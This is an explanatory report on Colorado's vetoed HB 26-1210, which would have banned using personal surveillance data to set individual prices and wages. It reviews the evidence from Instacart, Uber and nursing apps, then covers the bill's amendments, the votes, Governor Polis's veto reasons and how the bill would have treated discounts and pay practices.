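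Nearly three quarters of the items (74%) had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the widest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, for example, 8% of the volunteers saw a box of Wheat Thins for $3.99 while 62% saw it for $4.89. Whole carts varied less, by about 7% on average. Some items had the same price for everyone, and a shopper who got a low price on one item could get a high price on another. One volunteer with the cheapest cart got the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

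The estimate that got the most attention was that these gaps could cost a family $1,200 a year. The researchers started from a figure on Instacart's website that a household of four adults spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year in total. Seven percent of that is about $1,220.

The $1,200 figure is a poor estimate of what a typical family lost. The 7% appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive carts, since the totals Groundwork Collaborative lists for each store differ by roughly 4% to 8%. A family would lose $1,200 only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and always got the most expensive cart, compared with a family that always got the cheapest. Instacart similarly objected that the researchers had extrapolated from short tests of an unusual basket to a whole year, but it gave no estimate of its own in its post.

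The researchers described the $1,200 as a possible "cost swing," but others dropped that qualification. In an April 2026 letter to the Colorado Senate committee considering HB 26-1210, EPIC wrote that the experiments might cost "the average customer" that much.

### Chance or personal data?

EPIC also presented Instacart as an example of algorithms that adjust prices using consumer profiles. Colorado's bill covered software that analyzed data about people, so if Instacart chose at random which shoppers saw higher prices, the bill probably didn't cover its price tests, however unfair they seemed.

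The evidence suggests that the price differences came from random tests. The researchers asked volunteers about their age, income, gender and race, and none of these explained much about who saw higher prices. How often people had used Instacart didn't explain much either, although the researchers could check this only at the two Target stores. The volunteers in the conference room got results much like everyone else's, even though they were all in the same place. Instacart said that it had assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and store location, and that neither it nor its retail partners used personal data to set item prices.

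The researchers could have missed a small effect. They had fewer than 40 usable results per store on average, and the shoppers at one store fell into seven different price groups. They had no access to volunteers' browsing histories or Instacart's other data about them. Groundwork Collaborative pointed out that Instacart had described its software as able to use age, household income and purchase history in experiments, but nothing in the results suggests that Instacart did so here. Online stores have tested random prices before. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites a statement that Amazon issued in September 2000 about its own "random price testing".

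Instacart's denial did not cover every discount. The company told the researchers that food brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts and promotions. If a brand uses that data to choose who gets a coupon, the price a shopper pays depends partly on their behavior.

Instacart ended its tests of item prices on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out (Fortune, 2025). It promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. But the company told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test different promotions and discounts on customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). Colorado's bill probably would not have covered the random price tests that Instacart ended, but it might have covered some of the promotions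 that Instacart still allowed.

### What drivers' records show about Uber

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used Uber's own records, whereas the Instacart researchers had to infer that company's methods from screenshots. British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 UK Uber drivers requested theirs through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

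Uber used to calculate fares from distance and time, and took a fixed share of each one, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began using what it called dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had apparently extended the system across the UK. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either will cancel, and other factors that it doesn't disclose. This goes beyond ordinary dynamic pricing, because the fare can rise without the driver getting any of the increase.

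The table compares results from before and after the change. The pay figures leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for trips (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, counting only time driving to or carrying passengers (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
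| Average hourly pay of the 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Of the 114 drivers the researchers could follow through both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The drop in pay was much larger with waiting time included, because drivers were spending longer without a passenger. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but on some trips it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be larger on more expensive trips.

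Binns and colleagues do not claim that the new system caused all of this. Passenger demand and the number of drivers changed during the same period, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited heavily. The 258 volunteers were a small part of a UK workforce of about 100,000, and people who sign up with a campaign group may be unhappier with Uber than most drivers.

The study has another gap as evidence for a law like Colorado's, because it did not test whether Uber used a driver's own history to decide what to offer him. All of its results could have come from a formula that treats every driver alike but pays worse than the old one.

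Some of their results bear on the question indirectly. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average would have. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay. So drivers' old rules of thumb had stopped working, but pay was following a new pattern that depended mostly on the trip. This doesn't rule out personal adjustments, because trips vary so much in length that Uber could have cut one driver's pay by 10% without making the model noticeably less accurate.

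The researchers also found that drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. One might expect the opposite if Uber were paying less to drivers who accept almost anything. This evidence isn't decisive either, because drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay.

The best evidence that Uber tailors offers to individual drivers comes from its chief executive. In a February 2024 call with investors, which Binns and colleagues quote, he said Uber was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behavior, with the goal of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver." This could mean something harmless, such as sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or it could mean finding the driver who will do a trip for the least money. Either way, the remark suggests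 that Uber uses data about individual drivers to decide who gets which work. Colorado's bill counted task assignments that directly affect earnings as part of a wage.

EPIC's letter also cited a 2022 survey of several hundred gig workers in the Denver area, which found that drivers took home an average of $5.49 an hour after expenses. Pay that low would be a serious problem, but it doesn't show that platforms use personal data to set pay, because a platform could pay that little using the same formula for everyone.

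### Nurses who bid for shifts

*Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Ustek Spilda, 2024), a study for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, examines apps that hospitals and nursing homes use to fill shifts. It draws on interviews with 15 registered nurses and 14 nursing assistants who had worked through CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey or ShiftMed. Workers described paying fees to bid for shifts and winning them by offering to work for less than others. The apps also rated them, and a worker who canceled because of illness could lose later shifts.

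According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Uber for Nursing* page, the same app can pay two nurses different amounts for the same hour in the same hospital. Bidding alone could explain the difference. If one nurse offers to work for $31 an hour and another for $28, the app doesn't need a model to estimate what each will accept. This may be just as bad for the nurses, but a difference in pay doesn't prove that an app used their personal data.

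The paper suggests that nursing apps use personal data to set pay, saying they "may" consider what a nurse accepted before, how often she bids, or how much debt she has. CareRev advertises "AI-driven" labor pricing, which makes some use of data plausible. But interviews with workers cannot reveal what data went into a rate, and the paper doesn't identify an app that used a nurse's debts.

AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing Part II* (2026) describes a worker who pays $7.97 a day for a "safety fee" and two kinds of insurance, up from $6 for the same fees in 2024. Higher fees reduce her take-home pay, but a flat daily fee is not individualized.

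### Beyond gig work

For Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (2025), Dubal and Wilneida Negrón looked for individualized wage setting in ordinary jobs. They screened 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers and judged 20 highly likely to enable it. Five of the 20 made products for customer service, four for health care, one for delivery and one for manufacturing, while the other nine sold tools used across industries. Sixteen of the 20 connected their products directly to payroll or personnel systems, and most gave workers no way to see how the software affected their pay. The vendors' customers included Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive.

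Dubal and Negrón assessed products and did not examine anyone's pay records. They write that some products "very likely" lead to automated wage calculations and that they "suspect" customers use others to shape pay scales. A company on the customer list might use the software only to transcribe calls. The 20 vendors make up just 4% of those screened, although a few vendors can serve many employers.

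Much of what these products measure is performance, such as how a call center worker handles complaints. Tying a bonus to performance is quite different from guessing how badly someone needs the money, and Colorado's bill would have allowed some pay based on performance data if the employer disclosed it. Performance data can still be wrong. Dubal and Negrón cite a case from a 2022 White House document in which delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalized them when other cars cut them off.

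Employers have plenty of data they could use to set pay. In a national survey described in LPE Project's *Your Boss Is Probably Spying on You*, more than two thirds of US workers reported at least one kind of electronic monitoring. That figure does not show how many employers use the data to set individual pay.

### The stories told at the Capitol

The bill's sponsors and supporters made much more specific claims to Colorado legislators, according to The Sum & Substance's *Surveillance-data price- and wage-setting ban passes Senate, launching potential veto battle*. They said a travel company had raised airfares for people who searched for funeral arrangements, a test-preparation company had charged more in zip codes with many Asian residents, and employers had offered lower wages to people who searched for payday loans or divorce lawyers. The article doesn't name any of the companies or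 employers.

The test-preparation story is based on a 2015 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. It found that the Princeton Review charged different prices for the same online tutoring depending on the customer's zip code, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said it set prices by region, according to its costs and the competition, and not by race. The investigation supports the claim that pricing by zip code affected one group more than others, but it doesn't show a company building a profile of each customer. The findings were also more than ten years old when legislators heard the story.

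The funeral story seems to have started as the hypothetical example in the Senate Democrats' press release, which the article then presented as a real event. Without the name of an airline, a date or a pair of fares to compare, there is no good reason to believe it happened.

The payday-loan story is also unsupported. The closest research is the nursing study, which suggests that apps may consider a worker's debts. LPE Project's *Nursing on Demand* also says only that they may. This suggestion concerns debt rather than search histories, and gig apps rather than employers in general. The nursing study does not mention divorce lawyers.

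The Women's Foundation of Colorado told the Senate committee that a study had found a 7% pay gap between men and women who drive for Uber. The gap is real, but the researchers, who included Uber's chief economist, reported that neither the pay formula nor the system for assigning trips depended on a driver's gender. The study gives reason to worry about how a neutral formula affects different groups, but it is weak evidence that Uber uses personal data to pay women less.

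### "No conclusive evidence"

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, disagreed, writing in a letter to the same committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" of companies using personal data to charge individual consumers higher prices. Representative Javier Mabrey had told the House a month earlier that the practice was real.

The association's claim is defensible as worded. The FTC's staff did not identify a shopper who paid more because of her data, and the Instacart investigation looked hard for a link between prices and personal characteristics but didn't find one. But the claim is narrower than it may seem, because the same letter lists ways that companies use personal data to charge people less, such as a coupon for a shopper who left something in an online cart. These discounts are also individualized prices, and they are apparently common. EPIC's letter cites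 one vendor, Eagle Eye, that says it sends more than a billion individualized discounts a week.

Coupons also make it hard to tell who is paying a "higher" price. If a store charges $24 and sends half its customers a $4 coupon, the other half may be paying the normal price, or the store may have raised the price from $20 because it could send coupons. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the store would have charged without coupons. The association's statement was only about prices, and its letter did not discuss the evidence on wages.

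Surveys have not established how common these practices are. The association cited a March 2026 survey by the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, a business advocacy group, in which 35% of small businesses said they used an automated pricing tool, most often to plan discounts and promotions. That figure includes tools that use no personal data. *Personalised Pricing* also cites earlier research acknowledging that relatively little is known about the extent to which online sellers charge different people different prices.

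The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that individualized pricing is rare, because the practice is hard to detect. Hundreds of volunteers had to shop at the same time to show that Instacart's prices varied, and even then the screenshots weren't enough to determine why. Companies' pricing rules and test results could explain the variation, and the FTC can compel companies to hand over such records in its new inquiry.

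## How did the bill reach the governor, and why did he veto it?

HB 26-1210 was its sponsors' second attempt. In February 2025, Mabrey, Weissman, Jodeh and Representative Lorena García introduced House Bill 25-1264. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Data to Set Prices and Wages* (2025), it would have banned "surveillance-based discrimination," meaning the use of automated systems to set individualized prices or wages based on surveillance data. Officials could have sued for civil penalties, and people harmed by a violation could have sued individually or on behalf of a group.

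Polis's own administration was among the critics when the House Judiciary Committee heard testimony on April 2, 2025. Michael McReynolds, speaking for the Governor's Office of Information Technology, said the wage provisions largely duplicated existing worker protections, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bill Targeting Prices, Wages Set by Surveillance Data Shelved by Colorado Legislature*. Polis gave a similar reason for his veto a year later.

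Business groups had wider objections. Meghan Dollar of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce pointed out that legislators were still fixing an AI law they had passed in 2024. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Competitive Council called the harms "largely hypothetical." She warned that sweeping definitions, combined with a private right to sue, would encourage lawsuits over harmless practices.

Some of the supporters' examples were hypothetical. Nina DiSalvo, policy director at the law firm Towards Justice, said DoorDash might pay a driver less after he took out a payday loan. The unsupported payday-loan story that supporters told legislators in 2026 may have come from this example.

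On April 22, 2025, the sponsors asked the committee to shelve the bill, presumably because they lacked the votes to pass it. The committee voted 7–4 to postpone it indefinitely, which killed it for the year.

### How legislators narrowed the new bill

Democratic legislators announced a new version in January 2026 as part of their program to lower the cost of living, according to KUNC's *Polis vetoes “surveillance pricing,” arbitration and plastic waste reduction bills* (2026). Representative Jennifer Bacon, the House assistant majority leader, joined Mabrey as a lead sponsor, and they introduced the bill on February 13.

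As introduced, HB 26-1210 was close to the 2025 bill. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of that version describes a ban on using "automated decision systems," including technology used to "assist, inform, or replace human decision-making." A store manager who checked a report on a customer's habits before setting a price would arguably have been using one. The bill then changed three times.

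| Stage | Main changes |
|---|---|
| House committee, March 12 | The software had to be a substantial factor in the price or wage. "Behaviors" became "online behaviors." The separate right to sue disappeared, leaving the remedies in the Consumer Protection Act. |
| House floor, March 26 | Companies gained a defense for subscriptions and could refuse credit because of information in an application. The customer service defense now covered only prices below one the company had already offered. |
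| Senate floor, May 5 | The bill no longer covered lenders' credit decisions. Insurers got an exclusion in place of a defense they would have had to prove. Ride distance and ride time became examples of cost differences, and employers could base pay on seniority. |

Removing the separate right to sue addressed part of Beck's complaint from the year before. Customers and workers could still have sued under the Consumer Protection Act if they met its public impact requirement.

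One of the House's changes made the bill stricter. The committee's version had protected any good-faith discount a company gave in response to a customer's "inquiry," so a company might have quoted each caller a different price and called every quote a discount. The House made this harder by requiring the new price to be lower than an earlier offer.

The Senate's changes followed complaints from lenders. The Sum & Substance reported that Alison Morgan of the Colorado Bankers Association told a Senate committee that the bill treated many of the inputs to credit scores as surveillance data. She said lenders might stop using those inputs and lend less. Two weeks later, senators excluded credit decisions by banks and other listed lenders from the bill.

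The Senate did not change the right to see and correct data. The text of both the House version and the final bill gave this right only to workers, although the legislature's analysts had described the House version as giving it to consumers.

The amendments gave retailers less than they gave lenders. No amendment added a defense for coupons that a store sends only to customers its software selects. The House committee's version already required "equal terms" for group and loyalty discounts, and that requirement stayed in the bill. The House rejected six other floor amendments, and the Senate rejected four.

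### Who testified, and what they argued

Supporters outnumbered opponents at both committee hearings. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1210* (2026) lists 33 witnesses in favor, nine against and one who wanted amendments at the House committee's hearing on March 12. The General Assembly recorded 15 in favor, ten against and one who wanted amendments at the Senate committee's hearing on April 21. Turnout partly reflects organization and enthusiasm, and it provides little evidence of what most Coloradans thought.

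Supporters included unions, drivers' groups, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports, the League of Women Voters of Colorado and a disability rights coalition. Opponents represented chambers of commerce, retailers, home builders and technology companies, and bankers joined them in the Senate. Drivers' groups testified at both hearings, but no one from Uber, Lyft, DoorDash or Instacart is listed on either side, so committee members could not question those companies about how they set pay.

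Supporters' arguments were mostly about privacy and fairness. At a rally on the day of the Senate hearing, Jodeh said the bill would stop companies from secretly using personal data to find the most a person would pay or the least they would accept. She and Weissman also said it could help small businesses, which cannot afford the data their larger competitors have and might face individualized prices from suppliers. But Michael Smith of the National Federation of Independent Business, a small business lobby, testified against the bill that afternoon.

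Opponents focused on discounts. Andrew Wood of TechNet, a technology industry group, predicted "fewer discounts, fewer offers and higher prices." Business leaders' two main examples were a coupon for someone who leaves goods in an online cart and a restaurant loyalty club with better rewards for its higher tiers. They also said retailers would have trouble using data to find new customers.

On pay, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said the bill created uncertainty about common tools employers use to compare salaries with the market and assess performance. She asked for clearer definitions and a focus on "truly harmful conduct." Polis later made much the same request in his letter.

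### How many Democrats voted no

The bill passed every vote, though some were close.

| Date (2026) | Vote | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | House committee | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| March 27 | House | 39 | 24 | 2 |
| April 21 | Senate committee | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| May 6 | Senate | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| May 7 | House, final version | 41 | 23 | 1 |

The bill needed a sponsor's vote to get through each committee. Without Mabrey's vote in the House committee or Jodeh's in the Senate committee, the motion to advance it would have tied and failed.

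News reports differ on how many Democrats opposed the bill. The Sum & Substance counted one in the House and three in the Senate, while Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Governor Polis* (2026) said "a handful." The party totals help settle this, as Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats and 23 of the 35 Senate seats, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills* (2026).

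In March, 39 representatives voted for the bill, 24 voted against it, and two did not vote. The House had only 22 Republicans, so at least two Democrats voted no. The number was probably between two and four, because Klamann's *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats* reports that only Democrats supported the bill. If so, all 39 yes votes were Democratic, and the other four Democrats either voted no or did not vote.

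By the same reasoning, one or two Democrats voted against the final House version and three or four voted no in the Senate, so the count of three senators is plausible. House support grew from 39 votes in March to 41 in May, after the Senate had narrowed the bill.

### Two polls with different questions

Each side had a poll showing that the public agreed with it. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration and had testified for the bill, reported that 78% of respondents, whom Mabrey described as Coloradans, supported banning the use of personal data to set individual prices and wages. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, hired the polling company Morning Consult and reported that 70% of Coloradans opposed bills that could ban loyalty programs or online coupons.

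The Sum & Substance reported these results without the sample sizes or the full wording of the questions, so neither figure deserves much weight as a measurement. But the results do not contradict each other, since someone can dislike a store using her browsing history to set a price and also want to keep her coupons. If both figures were accurate for the same population, at least 48% of Coloradans would have held both opinions, because 78% and 70% add up to 48 points more than 100%.

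Both questions also left out information respondents might have wanted. The first, as reported, did not mention that companies use personal data to give discounts. The second described bills that could ban loyalty programs but did not mention that HB 26-1210 had a defense for programs that treated all members equally. Neither result shows what people would have thought of the actual bill after hearing both arguments.

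National polling suggests that few people connect surveillance pricing with savings. Gizmodo's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Ban* reported on a survey by GBAO Strategies and the United Food and Commercial Workers union, in which 68% of Americans worried that the practice would raise the cost of goods. Only 5% believed that companies used it to lower prices. The union represents grocery workers and has campaigned on the issue, and the question used the critics' term, "surveillance pricing."

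### The reasons Polis gave

Polis took no public position while legislators were debating the bill, but his office had said that it might "interfere with the free functioning of markets," according to Klamann. In the weeks after the bill passed, business groups pressed him for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to him on May 13 that the bill could disrupt routine practices that help consumers (*Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*, 2026). Five days later, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) gave him the example of a family that gets a coupon for a product it regularly buys, while a shopper with no interest in the product does not.

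Eight business groups, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Retail Council, also sent a joint request, according to TSS Colorado's *Surveillance data, arbitration bills that worried business get axe from Polis*. The legislature sent Polis the bill on May 29, and he vetoed it four days later.

In his veto letter, Polis wrote that he appreciated the sponsors' intentions and supported protecting consumers from price gouging. His main objection was that the bill was too broad. He wrote that the sponsors had tried to "capture any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" instead of defining and targeting unethical conduct. He feared this would discourage "perfectly acceptable uses of technology." However, the bill's definition of a substantial factor excluded incidental influences.

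His second objection was that the bill treated lower prices the same as higher ones. In the earlier diaper example, where the normal price is $20, the store would have needed a defense both for showing one shopper $18 and for showing the hurried parent $24. Polis saw the $24 price as the possible abuse and the $18 price as a benefit to the customer. He concluded that many Coloradans would lose discounts if he signed the bill.

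The sponsors answered with the bill's list of allowed discounts, but Polis considered the list part of the problem. He found "little comfort" in having legislators spell out which discounts were legal, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026). If the drafters had overlooked or poorly described a harmless discount, a store offering it could face a lawsuit under the Consumer Protection Act.

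The sponsors could not have fully answered this objection by adding more exceptions, because any list may leave something out. But many laws ban something and list exceptions, and people mostly tolerate the gaps. Gaps matter more when the ban covers a lot of ordinary business, so the objection depends heavily on whether Polis was right about the bill's breadth.

He also argued that Colorado already had a better tool in Senate Bill 26-189, a law on automated decisions that he had signed in May. He wrote that it would give consumers and workers more transparency when such technology led to an unfair price or wage, and that companies could be held accountable if their use of the technology violated the state's anti-discrimination law. In KUNC's summary, he claimed that HB 26-1210 was redundant. His technology office had made a similar objection to the 2025 bill's wage provisions, although his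 objection rested partly on the new law.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about discounts. If the new law already did what HB 26-1210 would have done, it should have threatened the same discounts. The two arguments are consistent if Polis meant that the new law dealt with the abuses and the rest of HB 26-1210 would only do harm. In that case, the two measures were not duplicates, and he was choosing transparency and anti-discrimination rules over a ban.

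Finally, Polis described the kind of law he would have preferred, writing that it made sense to address "unethical price gouging that targets a consumer with an unfair, significantly higher price." *Colorado's Governor Vetoed What Could Have Been the Strongest Ban*, a FindLaw article by Hansen, reported that he was advancing such a policy himself, and gave natural disasters as an example of when gouging occurs. Hansen seems to have misread Polis. In the sentence as Klamann quoted it, Polis was complaining that the bill used a broad framework "instead of advancing a policy" against egregious gouging, not announcing a proposal of his own.

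Polis's preferred rule would also be hard to define. Gouging after a disaster usually means charging everyone too much, so a rule against it would not stop a store from charging one parent $4 extra on an ordinary day. A rule against singling people out for a "significantly higher price" could apply to her, but legislators would have to decide whether $24 is significantly higher than $20, and what the normal price is if the store gives customers different discounts. A rule about high prices also would not protect a driver whose pay offer falls from $16 to $13. Polis suggested no equivalent rule for low pay in the passages that news outlets quoted.

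### Broad, but not "vague"

Polis called HB 26-1210 broad. *Colorado Governor Vetoes Overly Broad Algorithmic Pricing and Wage Setting Bill*, a post by Kim, Tonsager and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, summarizes his objection the same way. A broad law can still be clear, as a ban on all discounts would be. Polis did not call the bill's definitions vague in any passage that the post or news outlets quoted.

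The governor criticized "vagueness" on the same day in a different letter, which explained his veto of HB 26-1236, a bill on private arbitration that Mabrey also sponsored. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained that HB 26-1210's definition of surveillance data could cover "vague and everyday consumer uses."

Still, part of Polis's argument was about uncertainty. A store unsure whether its coupon fit one of the listed defenses might have dropped the coupon to be safe, even if a court would eventually have allowed it.

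### Why lawmakers could not override him

Under Article IV, Section 11 of Colorado's constitution, the legislature can override a veto with the votes of two thirds of all members in each chamber, or 44 representatives and 24 senators. Democrats were one seat short of those numbers in each chamber, and the bill's final votes were three short in the House and five short in the Senate.

The legislature could not vote to override the veto because its 2026 session had ended on May 13, almost three weeks earlier. The governor returns a vetoed bill to the legislature only while it is in session. After it adjourns for the year, he has 30 days to sign or veto the remaining bills, and he files any vetoed bill with the secretary of state.

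By the time the House finished with HB 26-1210 on May 7, legislators could not have forced Polis to decide on it before they adjourned, even by sending it to him that afternoon. A governor has ten days to decide on a bill during a session, and only six days remained. To force an earlier decision, the sponsors would have needed to pass the bill by early May, but the Senate postponed its floor debate several times between April 24 and May 5.

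Supporters can pass a new bill in a later session by ordinary majorities. Polis leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign it.

### The governor's record

The veto was unsurprising, as Polis has often resisted new rules for technology. He founded and sold two internet companies before he entered politics. A year earlier, he had vetoed House Bill 25-1004, which would have banned landlords from using certain algorithmic software to set rents. Every Democratic legislator had voted for that bill, according to Metzger (2025).

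That bill dealt with a different problem. Housing advocates said the software let competing landlords fix prices. Landlords could do that without knowing anything about a particular tenant. HB 26-1210 was about a company acting alone, using data on its own customers or workers to set individual prices or wages.

In both cases, though, Polis argued that a bill meant to save people money could end up costing them more. In the 2025 letter, quoted in Denver7's *Reactions to Polis' veto of rent-setting algorithm ban vary*, he expressed "grave concerns" about keeping companies that use algorithmic pricing software out of Colorado and warned that the ban could reduce the supply of rental housing when rents were already too high. Klamann cites a Biden administration study that supported the case for the rent bill, estimating that the software cost Denver renters more than $1,600 a year.

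HB 26-1210 was one of 12 bills that Polis vetoed in 2026, one more than in 2025 and the most in any of his eight years as governor. He signed 436, so vetoes were rare. Axios counted at least five vetoes in which he sided with the technology industry, including those of a 5% fee on purchases inside video games and of restrictions on self-driving commercial vehicles.

Polis's vetoes fit better with a general reluctance to let the state decide what companies may charge and how they may use new technology than with a simply pro-business outlook. He also vetoed a bill that would have stopped credit card companies from charging merchants fees on the sales tax part of a purchase, which the National Federation of Independent Business wanted. The federation had opposed HB 26-1210. He did accept some technology regulation in 2026, including SB 26-189 and a law protecting the earnings of children who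 appear in their parents' online videos.

### Reactions to the veto

Jodeh called the veto "a missed opportunity." Mabrey promised to reintroduce the bill in the next session and asked the Democrats running for governor whether they would sign it, according to Common Dreams (2026). Pat Garofalo, in the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gov. Polis’s Surveillance Pricing Veto Aligns with Big Tech* (2026), accused Polis of siding with dominant corporations against working people. EPIC also urged legislators to pass the bill again.

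George Slover of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, responded to Polis's argument by telling Gizmodo that the bill allowed any discount or loyalty program that disclosed its terms and treated everyone who qualified alike. Polis and the retailers objected to the equal-treatment requirement because a coupon chosen for one customer would not meet it.

Business groups welcomed the veto. Leslie Oliver of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have put common discounts and loyalty pricing "at legal risk." The National Retail Federation went further, saying it would have prohibited retailers from offering discounts and loyalty rewards, though the bill had defenses for both. Paul Singer, a former Texas consumer protection official who is now a partner at the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren, told Gizmodo that legislators should regulate companies' conduct,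 not the technology.

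## Would the bill have outlawed ordinary discounts and pay practices?

Polis and the bill's supporters were arguing about different kinds of discounts. The bill protected discounts that are public and open to anyone who qualifies, such as 10% off for teachers, but gave little protection to coupons that a store sends privately to customers its software has picked.

In the Colorado General Assembly's final text, the definitions are in section 6-1-1901. The eight price defenses, numbered (I) to (VIII), are in section 6-1-1902(1)(b), and the wage defense is in section 6-1-1902(2)(b). The table applies these clauses to nine cases, on the assumption that the company used software to analyze personal data. Otherwise, the bill would not have applied.

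| Case | Verdict | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A posted discount for all teachers | Allowed | Price defense (III)(B) names teachers |
| A surge price shown to everyone | Allowed | Price defense (II) covers supply and demand |
| A coupon for a shopper who abandoned an online cart | Banned, unless the store publishes the rule and applies it to everyone | No defense fits a private offer, but (III)(A) fits a public one |
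| Better rewards for a higher loyalty tier | Arguable, probably allowed | Price defenses (III)(A) and (IV) |
| Loyalty coupons tailored to purchase history | Banned in their usual form | Price defense (IV) requires equal terms for all members |
| A discount to stop a cancellation | Allowed if the customer asked to cancel | Price defense (V)(D) |
| A salary offer from market-benchmark software | Arguable | The wage defense accepts only data about the individual worker |
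| A sales commission | Allowed if the employer discloses how it works | Wage defense (I)(B) and (II) |
| A driver's offer based on trips that driver has accepted before | Arguable, probably banned | Wage defense (I)(B) depends on what "performance" means |

### Public discounts and private coupons

The NRF said after the veto that the bill would have stopped retailers from offering "targeted savings to groups like military veterans, teachers and senior citizens." But the bill's defense (III)(B) lists all three groups. A retailer would have lost the defense only by favoring some members of a group over others, for example by guessing from browsing histories which customers are teachers and emailing an unadvertised discount code only to those who rarely shop there.

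The NRF also said the bill would have prevented retailers from recommending products based on shopping history. But the bill regulated prices, not recommendations. A store could have shown a runner more running shoes, as long as it charged her the same price as anyone else.

The bill would also have allowed surge pricing. Defense (II) covers price changes based on supply and demand and sets no limit on their size, so a ride-hailing company could have tripled every fare on New Year's Eve.

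A discount for an abandoned cart is harder for a store to defend. Suppose a shopper puts a $60 jacket in her cart and leaves the site, and the next day the store's software emails her a code for $9 off. The software has recorded an online behavior and used it to cut her price by 15%, which is more than an incidental change. In its letter to the Senate committee, Chamber of Progress pointed out that the customer service defense covers only discounts given "in response to" something like a complaint or a request to cancel.

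The store could try defense (V)(E), which covers "other customer service interactions" in which a company lowers a price it has already offered to keep a customer. She saw the $60 price first, and the store is trying to keep her. But she never contacted the store, and it would be hard to call an automated email a customer service interaction.

Under defense (III)(A), the store could more safely announce that anyone who leaves goods in a cart for a day gets 15% off, and then give the discount to everyone who does. This would be legal but would defeat the purpose, because regular customers would learn to wait a day.

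Business leaders also asked about loyalty clubs with better rewards for higher tiers. Defense (IV) requires a club to offer its discount on equal terms to "all members." If gold members get 15% off and silver members get 5%, a silver member could argue that the club does not offer her the gold price. The club could answer that anyone who spends $500 a year becomes a gold member. The club has the better argument, partly because defense (III)(A) separately protects discounts with published criteria, including criteria "related to volume purchases." A club that assigned tiers using a secret score could not rely on either defense.

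Chamber of Progress overstated its case on simpler rewards when it listed a free drink after ten purchases among the offers the bill would have made illegal. A coffee shop that publishes that rule and applies it to everyone is giving a volume discount. EPIC used nearly the same example in its letter, a punch card for a free tenth coffee, to illustrate what the bill allowed.

Chamber of Progress was right, though, about tailored loyalty coupons. A supermarket that sends $2 off cereal only to members who buy cereal every week is not offering the discount on equal terms to all members. It could publish a rule such as "buy cereal four weeks in a row and get $2 off the fifth box," but many stores choose recipients with a statistical model that weighs many signals. Those criteria would be hard to publish in any useful form, and a store would probably not want competitors to read them.

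Senator Cleave Simpson's amendment, *HB1210_L.027*, would have let loyalty programs target offers by purchase history, preferences or behaviors. Programs would have had to disclose the targeting in their terms and give the same offer to every member who met the criteria. The Senate rejected the amendment on May 5. That vote would have made it harder for a store to argue that the final text already allowed such offers, though legislators can oppose an amendment for many reasons.

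The bill's rules were much looser for discounts offered to customers who ask to cancel. Defense (V)(D) covers a good-faith discount in response to a cancellation request and does not require equal terms. An internet provider could have used software to offer one departing customer $10 off and another $30 off.

So the bill would have allowed some clearly individualized discounts. Oddly, a company could have offered a tailored discount to a customer who threatened to leave, but not to one who quietly stopped buying. A "we miss you" code for a lapsed rider, another of Chamber of Progress's examples, would have had the same legal problem as the abandoned-cart coupon.

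### Benchmarks, commissions and trip offers

Suppose a hospital hiring an accountant buys software that estimates what accountants with five years' experience earn in Denver, and offers an applicant the estimate, $80,000. The pay data the software analyzed might count as surveillance data, because the bill's definition included data about a group to which the worker belongs. But the data also had to come from observing, surveilling or making inferences about a consumer or worker, and a salary survey that employers fill in might not meet that condition. If the hospital offers every applicant the same $80,000, it also has a good argument that the offer is not individualized.

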